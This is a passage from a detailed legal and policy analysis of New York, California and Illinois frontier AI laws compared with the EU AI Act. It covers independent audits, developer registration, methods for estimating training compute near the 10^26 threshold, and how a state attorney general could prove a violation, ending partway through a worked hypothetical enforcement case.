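Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois does, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2027 would qualify on 1 January 2028, so the requirement would apply to it from 31 March. It would then have to hire an auditor every year, though the act sets no deadline for completing the audit.

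Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with frontier model safety experts. It gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the agency and the attorney general. Skipping the audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

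The act doesn't specify whether the auditor should check training compute. The audit covers compliance with section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The compute threshold is in section 5, with the other definitions, and the duty to file is in section 18. An auditor could reasonably start from the developer's own list of frontier models and check only whether the developer has met its duties for each one.

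But that list might be incomplete. Suppose a developer has a flagship model at 4 × 10^26 operations and a second model that it estimates at 9.6 × 10^25. If the correct figure for the second model is 1.05 × 10^26, the developer violated section 10 by not publishing a transparency report when it released that model. An auditor who accepts the developer's figure can't find the violation. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where auditors routinely look for items that a company has left out of its accounts. By analogy, the auditor should at least examine the count for any model close to the threshold, and the right to necessary materials should extend to the records behind that count.

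Many auditors will probably accept the compute figures without checking them unless the agency or the attorney general asks for more. Recalculating the compute used in a training run takes specialist work, and the auditor has to report only whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether the auditor looked at compute, unless the developer redacts that part as a trade secret.

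Only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so the audit can't test a company's claim to be exempt. It could reveal that a covered company has miscounted one of its models, but a company that wrongly believes it has no frontier model will not be audited.

### Comparison with an EU notice

A company that files a disclosure statement or an EU notice accepts that it meets a legal test, but the two documents contain different information.

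| | New York | Illinois | EU notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company | The company | A model |
| Training compute | Not required by the statute | Not required by the statute | An estimate to two significant figures, with the method |
| Ownership | Required | Required | Not a main part of the notice |
| Deadline | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Same | Two weeks after the model meets the test, or after the provider knows that it will |
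| Renewal | Every two years, or on certain changes | Every year, or on certain changes | None on a schedule; a new model needs its own notice |
| Chance to argue for an exemption | None | None | Yes, with the notice |
| Public result | A list of developers on file | A list of developers on file | A list of models, apparently not yet public |
| Maximum fine for not filing | $1,000 a day, and probably up to $1 million in a first suit | Same | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

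An EU notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the test, so the AI Office receives a number it can question. The states receive a name, addresses and a list of owners. If a company files in New York in January 2027 and trains three more frontier models by the end of the year, its filing will contain no information about them.

New York and Illinois are more transparent than the EU, which keeps its notices confidential. Both states must publish the names of the developers that file. DIGIT must leave the contact details out of its published list, which suggests that it could publish the rest of the statement.

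### What a missing name reveals

Suppose a publicly traded company with $3 billion in revenue is missing from New York's list, but sells a chatbot throughout the United States that performs about as well as those of the companies on it. In California, an outsider who found no framework from a company might wonder whether its revenue was too low for the law to apply. Here the revenue is public, and a company selling a chatbot nationwide is clearly operating in New York. The company must either believe that none of its models passed 10^26 operations or have failed to file, so a journalist or the attorney general's staff would know to ask it about compute.

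The company doesn't have to answer, though. A company that denies that it is covered files nothing, so it makes no statement that DIGIT could punish as false. In the EU, the Commission could formally request the same company's compute figure and fine it for a wrong answer.

The Illinois list adds little to New York's, because the definitions are nearly the same and a model available online will usually be operating in both states. A company on only one of the lists would need to explain why.

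The filing duty therefore makes possible coverage disputes easier to notice but does little to settle them. It would help more if DIGIT asked each company on file for the compute of all its large models, since the state could then see which ones the company had placed just below the threshold. The form would still miss companies that are not on file.

### Preparations in December 2026

New York has a portal and has begun hiring staff. Governor Kathy Hochul planned DIGIT to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws generally, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, so the frontier law will be only part of its work. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that DIGIT's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, who will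 oversee the law's rollout as deputy director. Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the rollout, and more full-time hires were due within weeks or months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and suggests that it may seek a similar role in AI.

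DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any covered company. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) nonetheless lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register. Both are very likely covered, but the list is the publication's judgment, not the state's. The same article reports that a spokesperson would not give details of how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

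A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) names Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, as the unit's incoming head and reports that hiring is under way. The state is also setting up a $55 million research center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The center's technical staff could also help in a dispute over compute, though nobody has announced that as one of its tasks.

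DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulations as of early December 2026. Because of the comment period, an ordinary regulation proposed now would come too late for the 1 January deadline, so the first companies to register will probably have only the statute and the portal's form to follow.

The Illinois agency has the same deadline for its form and its first fee. Audits start a year later, and the act doesn't direct any public body to write standards for them. Unless the agency offers guidance, developers and the auditors they hire will decide whether to check compute.

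## Measuring training compute near a threshold

A developer's compute figure is an estimate, whether an Illinois auditor, the AI Office or someone else checks it. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) describe two standard ways to estimate training compute and stress that both give only an approximation. One uses the model's architecture and the amount of training data, and the other uses the chips and the training time. The error hardly matters for a model at 5 × 10^26 operations, but close to 10^26 it can determine whether a state law applies.

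### Estimating from the architecture

The architecture estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model processes the text and makes a prediction, which takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. It calculates how the error depends on each parameter, and also on the inputs to each layer so that it can continue to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six.

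Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their parts. If such a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 400 billion per token, a calculation based on all 2 trillion would overstate its compute fivefold. Tokens count every time the model trains on them. In one example, the Commission counts 61 billion tokens repeated 164 times as about 10 trillion.

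A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens is just under the state threshold:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The formula leaves out some compute, mainly for the calculations that relate the words in a passage to each other, which need more compute as passages get longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They call the difference small, which is fair for most purposes, but the same correction would raise the example above the threshold, to about 1.03 × 10^26.

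### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware estimate is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. According to Erben and colleagues, it is usually between 20 and 60 percent for language models.

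Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.59 × 10^26 operations in total.

| Average utilization | Training compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 35% | 9.1 × 10^25 | No |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
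| 60% | 1.56 × 10^26 | Yes |

The run crosses the threshold at a utilization of about 38.6 percent. At 40 percent, stopping three days earlier would keep it below.

A developer can measure its own utilization, but it needs an average over the whole run, including slow periods and breakdowns. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip.

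### When the two estimates disagree

If both examples describe the same training run, the architecture estimate (9.6 × 10^25) and the hardware estimate at 40 percent utilization (1.04 × 10^26) differ by only 8 percent but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Real estimates are often further apart. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

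The hardware estimate covers everything the chips did during the run, while the architecture estimate covers only the work included in the formula. A large gap between them can mean that the developer left something out of the formula or guessed utilization poorly. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both figures and combine them with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. In the example, the mean is 9.98 × 10^25, which is 0.2 percent below the threshold and too close to establish whether the run crossed it.

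### The Commission's 30 percent margin

The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines lets a provider estimate training compute by any method if, in the provider's best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. The Commission also expects the provider to document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty.

The margin appears to be unchanged as of early December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, describes no change to it. The update gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the European Commission's page dates them to 18 July 2025.

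For an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25, the margin runs from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. The hardware figures at 35 and 40 percent utilization both fall within it, so any of the three figures should be acceptable in a notice. The choice does not affect coverage in the EU, because the whole range is far above the 10^25 threshold.

The margin would matter for a model a tenth as large. An estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 has a range of 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25, which includes the EU threshold of 10^25. The guidelines don't specify whether the provider of such a model must notify the Commission. It probably should, because under the guidelines a provider may have to give notice once its model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold.

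The margin sets how accurate an estimate must be but does not move the threshold. If the smaller model actually used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption applied to it all along. A careful, documented estimate would still help the provider argue for a low fine.

The margin is also lopsided, because the 30 percent is a share of the reported figure. A provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report anything from 9.2 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 and stay within the margin. A report at the low end would place the model below the threshold, but it would be acceptable only if it was the provider's honest best estimate.

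### No method or margin in the states

The three state laws specify neither a method for estimating compute nor a margin of error. A developer with estimates of 9.6 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26 has no official guidance on which to use. If a court later finds the higher estimate more accurate, the model will have been a frontier model from the start.

A cautious developer could apply the EU's 30 percent margin to its own compute estimates. If actual compute may be up to 30 percent higher than the estimate, any model estimated at above about 7.7 × 10^25 could be over the threshold.

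### Which operations count

Both formulas require agreement on which operations to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute from activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to those capabilities, with exceptions listed in its annex. The state definitions include later training as well as the original run and list no exceptions.

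| Use of compute | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Excluded | Not mentioned |
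| Failed experiments | Excluded if they contributed only lessons for researchers | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Not mentioned |
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts the same as high-precision | Integer and floating-point operations count; precision not mentioned |

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task and then trains on some of them. Generating attempts needs only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per active parameter per token. Suppose the example model generates 3 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 1 trillion of them. The training adds 2.4 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.84 × 10^25. Generating the attempts adds another 2.4 × 10^24, for a total of 1.008 × 10^26. The generation almost certainly counts in the EU, because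 the attempts are private synthetic data. It probably counts in the states too, since this kind of training can't work without the attempts.

Generating training data can take more compute than training on it. In their case study of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues found that choosing each move took about 500 times as much compute as training on it.

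**Synthetic data.** Erben and colleagues recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because the data serves the same purpose as human writing and auditors would struggle to identify it in a data set. They acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting it, and the Commission followed the recital. In the states, a developer could argue that producing data is preparation for training, much like paying people to write it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the compute behind AI models, reports that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget, which it calls an extreme case. An extra quarter would raise the example from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. A developer that bought the data from another company may be unable to find out how much compute went into it.

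**Teacher models.** Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^26 operations and uses its outputs to train a student model with 4 × 10^25. The Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total, but not the compute used to run the teacher, which probably counts as generating private synthetic data. The state definitions mention neither. In New York, it would be hard to argue that the teacher's training counts toward the student's total, because the legislature removed a clause on distilled models in March 2026.

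An abandoned training run contributes nothing to the final model's parameters, so a developer has a good argument under any of the laws for leaving it out of the compute total. Crashes are a smaller problem. When chips fail, a developer usually restarts from a saved copy and repeats the lost work, which a hardware estimate counts but an architecture estimate doesn't. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures lowered utilization by about 1 percent in Llama 3's training.

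**Recomputation.** A developer can save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating all of them repeats the whole forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight and the total in the example to 1.28 × 10^26. The EU excludes the repeated operations, which is sensible because they add nothing to the model's capabilities. The state laws cover a model trained "using" more than 10^26 operations, which, read literally, includes the repeated ones. A developer could reasonably argue against this reading but would have no text to cite.

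The developer also needs to know whether its utilization figure includes recomputation. The usual figure for language models is based on how many tokens the chips process per second, so it excludes recomputation, but a figure based on how busy the chips are would include it.

Chips can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Counting all operations equally prevents a developer from reducing its total by using less precise numbers. But Article 51(2) refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained partly in integer arithmetic could argue that those operations don't count in the EU. The state laws count integer operations too.

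**Merged models.** Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, trains each copy with another 5 × 10^24 operations, and averages the two copies' parameters. The total is 9 × 10^25 if the shared training counts once and 1.7 × 10^26 if it counts twice. Erben and colleagues would count it once, which is surely right, since the developer performed those operations only once. The state laws have no rule on merging.

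If another company later modifies the model, the state definitions count the original compute toward the new model's total. The Commission uses its one-third rule to decide whether that company becomes a provider.

Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of a model's compute, because thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. That exemption makes sense for choosing which models deserve a regulator's attention, but it doesn't work for a fixed legal limit, because the reinforcement learning in the example is under 5 percent of the total and still takes the model over the threshold.

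### Estimates by outsiders

Outside researchers use the same two formulas with less information. To estimate compute from hardware, Epoch AI looks for the type and number of chips, the training time and the number format. If the developer hasn't published the format, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one. If the utilization rate is missing, it looks at comparable models from the same period, and it considers 30 to 50 percent typical for large runs. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30 percent for language models but were unsure which rate was best.

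An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and days in the example would still estimate between 7.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations, depending on the utilization rate they assumed. If they also couldn't tell whether the developer had used 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, the upper figure would double to 2.6 × 10^26. Most developers publish less information than this example assumes. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that Epoch's database had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023.

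Outside estimates may also be biased. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its models' compute had typically been too high.

Epoch AI's totals also don't match the EU's definition. They include pre-training and post-training compute but not synthetic data generation, so they can be lower than the figure the provider should report to the Commission. Epoch AI's method is closer to the state definitions. An estimate of 5 × 10^26 would be good evidence that a model is over the state threshold, while an estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 would only be a reason to ask the developer for its records.

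### Epoch AI's criticism of compute rules

In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that even an accurate count of training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, partly because some training improves a model far more per operation than other training. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1, a model with extra training in reasoning, scored 77 percent. Epoch AI believes the extra training used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though it is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. o1 also took longer to reason through each question, so the comparison overstates the effect of training.

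The article also objects that many rules ignore the compute used for teacher models, reward models and synthetic data. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Web search and coding tools can also make a model more capable without further training.

The paper suggests combining compute with capability tests, researching better measures, or regulating companies and uses of AI instead of individual models. It doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute, partly because the most capable models will probably continue to use the most.

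This criticism applies more strongly to the state laws, which rely on training compute alone. Including more kinds of compute in the total would make it a better guide to capability but harder to calculate. For example, including the compute used to train a teacher model would reflect much of what a distilled model gained from it, but a company that distilled a competitor's model would have to guess how much compute the competitor used.

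## How a state attorney general could prove that a threshold was crossed

A state that sues a developer for ignoring its frontier AI law has to convince a court that the model took more than 10^26 operations, but doesn't have to establish the exact total. For a model at 5 × 10^26, that should be easy once the state has the developer's records. Near the threshold, the case would depend on which records survive and how the court interprets the law's short definition of a covered model.

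### What the state has to prove

Suppose a developer has published no framework and denies ever training a frontier model. To collect a penalty, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, that it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, that its connection to the state is enough for the statute to apply, and that it breached a duty that carries a penalty.

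Revenue will usually be the easiest of these to prove. A listed company's accounts are almost enough to prove it, and the state can obtain a private company's accounts. A connection to the state should rarely be hard to prove either. New York's statute requires one, but a single paying customer there would probably be enough. The California and Illinois definitions don't require one, but the courts there still need jurisdiction over the company. A developer with no offices, servers or customers in California could argue that the US Constitution prevents the state from regulating it.

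The simplest breach to prove is a missing framework, because anyone can check whether a company has published one on its website. The state doesn't have to show that the model harmed anyone.

In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. A planning document might therefore prove that the company owed a framework, even if nobody can reconstruct how many operations the run used. It is harder to prove that a company owed a transparency report, because that duty applies only to a model that actually passed the threshold.

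None of the three statutes makes knowledge an element of these violations, so an honest miscount should affect only the size of the penalty. A developer also can't avoid liability by publishing the documents after the state complains. Business groups asked California for at least 60 days to correct violations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law has no such grace period.

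The state bears the burden of proof. The statutes set no special standard for penalty suits, so the ordinary civil standard should apply, under which the state must show that each element is more likely true than not. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a higher standard for employers accused of retaliating against whistleblowers, but not for the attorney general in penalty suits. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must justify the punishment by "clear and convincing evidence."

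### Penalties and who can seek them

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be penalized | Large frontier developers only | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who can sue | Only the attorney general | The attorney general; no private lawsuits | Only the attorney general |
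| Breaches that carry a penalty | Missing documents, prohibited false statements, unreported incidents, departures from the developer's own framework | Same | Same, plus failing to have an audit |
| Separate fine by an agency | None | $1,000 a day for not filing | Same |

Legislators in California and New York lowered these maximums before the laws took effect. The California committee reports a cut from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's original maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing of the Illinois act that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

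Smaller frontier developers face none of these penalties, but California's attorney general might still be able to sue them under the state's Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek injunctions and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful business practices. An injunction would also be useful against a large developer, since SB 53's penalty section does not authorize an order requiring a company to publish its framework.

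District attorneys can also bring unfair competition cases, and according to an opinion by the California Attorney General, they have the same kind of subpoena power as state department heads. A developer would object that only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, but that objection might fail because the statute reserves only the penalty "described in this section" to the attorney general.

### Investigating before a lawsuit

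California's attorney general has the clearest power to investigate. As head of the state Department of Justice, the attorney general can subpoena documents and testimony, inspect records and send written questions under *Government Code section 11181*.

The state needs very little suspicion to begin an investigation. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), which arose from an antitrust investigation of concrete block makers. The court compared the state's investigative power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. It required only that the agency have authority over the subject, that its demand not be too indefinite, and that the information sought be reasonably relevant.

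The California Court of Appeal's decision in *State Water Resources Control Board v. Baldwin & Sons, Inc.* (2020) largely answers the objection that a state can't demand a developer's compute records before showing that the law covers the developer. The board suspected that a housing development in Lake Forest was polluting nearby creeks, and it demanded financial records from companies that had not signed the project's permit. The court upheld the demand, citing an earlier decision that allows an agency to use subpoenas to learn whether a company falls within its jurisdiction. It also accepted that the board needed to know how the companies were related and who controlled the project. An attorney general could use the same reasoning to investigate a developer's affiliates.

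New York's attorney general would probably rely on Executive Law section 63(12), which covers repeated or persistent fraud and illegality in business and lets the office issue subpoenas. To uphold a subpoena, New York courts require legal authority, some factual basis for the inquiry, and documents reasonably related to it. That is a slightly higher bar than California's, but a credible outside estimate that training compute exceeded 10^26 operations should meet it. Operating for months without a required framework would plausibly count as persistent illegality.

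Illinois has the weakest investigative powers of the three states. Its frontier AI law has no subpoena clause. The attorney general can issue subpoenas under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, but only to investigate practices that the act prohibits, and failing to publish a framework may not be one. A misleading public claim about a model is more likely to qualify. Illinois could also get evidence from California, because section 11181 lets California share what it finds with prosecutors in other states who are responsible for investigating the same unlawful activity and agree to keep it confidential.

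### How a developer can resist a subpoena

A developer in California can refuse to comply with a subpoena and wait for the state to ask a court for an order. *Gone Fishing?*, a legal article on these subpoenas, lists the usual objections as unreasonable search, self-incrimination and privacy. A company can't raise the self-incrimination objection, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Brovelli*. A developer would do better to challenge the scope of the demand. A subpoena for every experiment log since 2023 might be too broad, but one for the configuration, token counts and chip-hours of a single named model would be hard to resist.

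Procedural mistakes by the state can also help the developer. In *Brovelli*, a lower court had fined a company $500 for ignoring a subpoena and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents. The Supreme Court annulled the order because the state had served the papers on a sales manager and an office manager instead of an officer.

A developer that resists mainly gains time. In the water board's case, the two sides negotiated for seven months before the board went to court in 2018. The trial court ordered production but suspended its order during the appeal, which ended in January 2020. Delay matters because California generally gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty, and SB 53 doesn't set a longer period. The attorney general could argue that a missing framework is a continuing violation, or ask the developer to agree to extend the deadline. Otherwise,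 the state may have to sue before it has seen the logs.

### Discovery and trade secrets

Once the state has sued, it can use discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. It can demand documents, require written answers under oath, question engineers, and have the company send a representative to testify about how it measured compute. It can also subpoena cloud providers and chip suppliers. Discovery is often slower than an investigative subpoena and is limited to the issues in the lawsuit. But if a developer refuses to cooperate, the court can sanction it, for example by treating a disputed fact as proved.

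The developer will probably claim that its parameter counts and training data are trade secrets. California law lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless doing so would conceal fraud or cause injustice. Here a judge would probably order disclosure, because the state can't prove its case without the parameter count. The judge would normally issue a protective order allowing only lawyers and outside experts to see the records, perhaps on a computer at the developer's office. The experts would need the number of active parameters and training tokens, but not the training data itself.

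In the water board's case, the court approved a similar arrangement for financial records. The board agreed to keep them out of its administrative record and not to release them under public records laws. California also makes it a misdemeanor for a public officer to disclose evidence obtained through an investigative subpoena.

Keeping the total secret through a trial is harder, because courts presume that their records are open. A judge might seal the model's architecture but would struggle to explain a judgment without stating roughly how many operations it took to train the model. Some developers may care more about that disclosure than about a $1 million penalty.

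### Which evidence is strongest

The table ranks the evidence by how directly it shows the compute of one particular model.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can prove | How the developer would attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training logs and run configurations | Tokens, active parameters, chips and time for a named run | The logs include operations that the law doesn't count |
| 2 | Internal compute budgets | What the company planned and thought it had used | Plans changed, or the budget included other projects |
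| 3 | EU notices | The developer's own estimate and method | EU counting rules differ, and the notice may predate training |
| 4 | Employees | How to read the logs, where records are, what managers knew | The witness saw only part of the run or has a grievance |
| 5 | Cloud invoices | Chip-hours that the developer rented | Chips sat idle or worked on other models |
| 6 | Chip purchases and power records | How much compute a data center could have supplied | The same chips trained several models and served customers |
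| 7 | System cards and other public statements | Admissions about size, data or compute relative to an older model | The wording is vague or was only marketing |
| 8 | Outside estimates | A reason to investigate | The estimate depends on assumptions |
| 9 | Securities filings | Revenue and total spending on data centers | They contain almost nothing about a single model |

Logs and configurations are the strongest evidence because an expert can recalculate the total compute from them without relying on anyone's summary. They are most convincing when two independent records, such as the token count and the chips' measured speed, lead to similar totals. Internal budgets are weaker evidence of the total but often better evidence of intent.

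An EU notice would be valuable evidence because the developer wrote it for a regulator that can fine it for misleading information. The Commission has to keep notices confidential and is unlikely to give one to a state. But the developer has its own copy, and the Commission's duty of confidentiality doesn't obviously prevent an American court from ordering the developer to produce it under a protective order. A notice reporting 2 × 10^26 operations would come close to proving that the threshold was crossed, but one reporting 1.1 × 10^26 would not. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so the actual figure in the second case could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26.

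Invoices and power records are mainly useful for limiting how much computation a company could have done. A data center with 70,000 chips like the Nvidia H100 draws about 98 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. In 60 days at 40 percent utilization, it could perform about 1.45 × 10^26 operations. Electricity bills could show that the center ran at full load for those 60 days, but not whether it was training one model or several. They would be more conclusive in showing that a company had not crossed the threshold if its data centers had never drawn more than 5 megawatts, since it would need years to get there with the same type of chip.

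Securities filings come last for compute but first for revenue. A company would struggle to deny the sales it had reported to its investors.

### Employees who know the count

The engineers who run the training cluster are the people most likely to know how much compute a model used. SB 53's special whistleblower protection probably excludes most of them because it covers only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It also excludes contractors, whom the legislature removed in late amendments. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) criticizes the amendments for narrowing who is protected.

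A developer may not punish a qualifying safety researcher for telling the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that the company has violated SB 53. A missing framework is such a violation. The researcher can ask a court for a quick order against retaliation and recover legal fees after winning. But many safety researchers will know what a model can do without knowing how many tokens it was trained on.

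California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, also covers the engineers, and their compute count doesn't have to be right. If an engineer reports a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and a court later finds 9.7 × 10^25, the law should still protect her as long as her belief was reasonable. She can use the attorney general's hotline, which must keep her identity confidential during the initial review.

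The general law has an exception for employers that act against employees for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, which could matter here because a developer may treat its compute totals as trade secrets. SB 53's own protection has no such exception. Federal law gives people immunity from trade secret lawsuits when they disclose a secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation. That should stop the company from suing the engineer for trade secret theft, but it is less clear whether it would stop the company from firing her. She would be safer reporting confidentially to the attorney general than speaking to a journalist, and safer disclosing the total and how she calculated it than copying the model's code.

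Illinois protects such an engineer more clearly. Its frontier AI law has the same narrow special protection as California's, but it also amended the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who in good faith reports a violation of the AI law, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text.

The New York State Senate's amended text of the state's frontier law has no whistleblower section, so the engineer would have to rely on Labor Law section 740, which covers independent contractors as well as current and former employees. Section 740 generally requires a good-faith attempt to tell the employer before going to a public body. One exception applies when the employee reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence, which is a real possibility when the evidence is a set of logs.

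### A case at 1.1 × 10^26

Suppose a San Francisco developer that had $3 billion in revenue in 2026 releases a model on 1 February 2027. The developer publishes a short product document but no framework. A spokesperson tells reporters that the model is "not a frontier model under California law".

In April, a research group estimates that the model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, based on a news report that the developer rented 64,000 chips for 55 days and an assumed utilization of 36 percent. Suppose such estimates fall within a factor of 1.5 of the truth about two times out of three, and are too high as often as too low. The chance that the model passed 10^26 would then be about 59 percent. If the estimates instead run 20 percent too high on average, the chance falls to about 42 percent. Either figure would easily justify a subpoena, but a court shouldn't find a violation on this estimate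 alone.

In May, an engineer calls the attorney general's hotline. She says that reinforcement learning took far more compute than outsiders think and names the system that stores the logs. The attorney general subpoenas the developer and its cloud provider. The provider's invoices show 84.5 million chip-hours, equal to 64,000 chips running for 55 days. At a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip, pre-training alone would have passed the threshold if average utilization was above 32.9 percent.

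The developer replies that a quarter of those hours went to experiments and another model. If so, utilization would have had to exceed 43.8 percent for pre-training to pass the threshold. If every utilization rate between 30 and 50 percent is equally likely, the chance that pre-training passed the threshold is 86 percent if it used all the hours and 31 percent if it used three quarters of them. To show from the invoices that a crossing was more likely than not, the state would therefore have to disprove the developer's account of the disputed quarter.

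The developer refuses to hand over its logs. In October, a court orders it to produce them, but the developer appeals and the order is suspended. With the one-year deadline approaching, the attorney general sues in January 2028 based on the invoices and the engineer's account. In June, the judge in the lawsuit orders the developer to produce the logs under a protective order.

The logs show a model with 300 billion active parameters that processed 50 trillion tokens in pre-training. After a fault, the developer discarded the results of 3 trillion of those tokens and repeated the work. In reinforcement learning, the model generated 20 trillion tokens of attempts and trained on 4.5 trillion. The state's expert applies the standard formula, then adds 5 percent for the operations the formula leaves out, a figure that comes from a detailed calculation using the configuration files.

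| Part of training | Operations | Does the developer dispute that it counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training that produced the final model | 8.88 × 10^25 | No |
| Discarded pre-training | 5.7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training on attempts in reinforcement learning | 8.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Generating the attempts | 1.26 × 10^25 | Yes |
| **Total** | **1.16 × 10^26** | |

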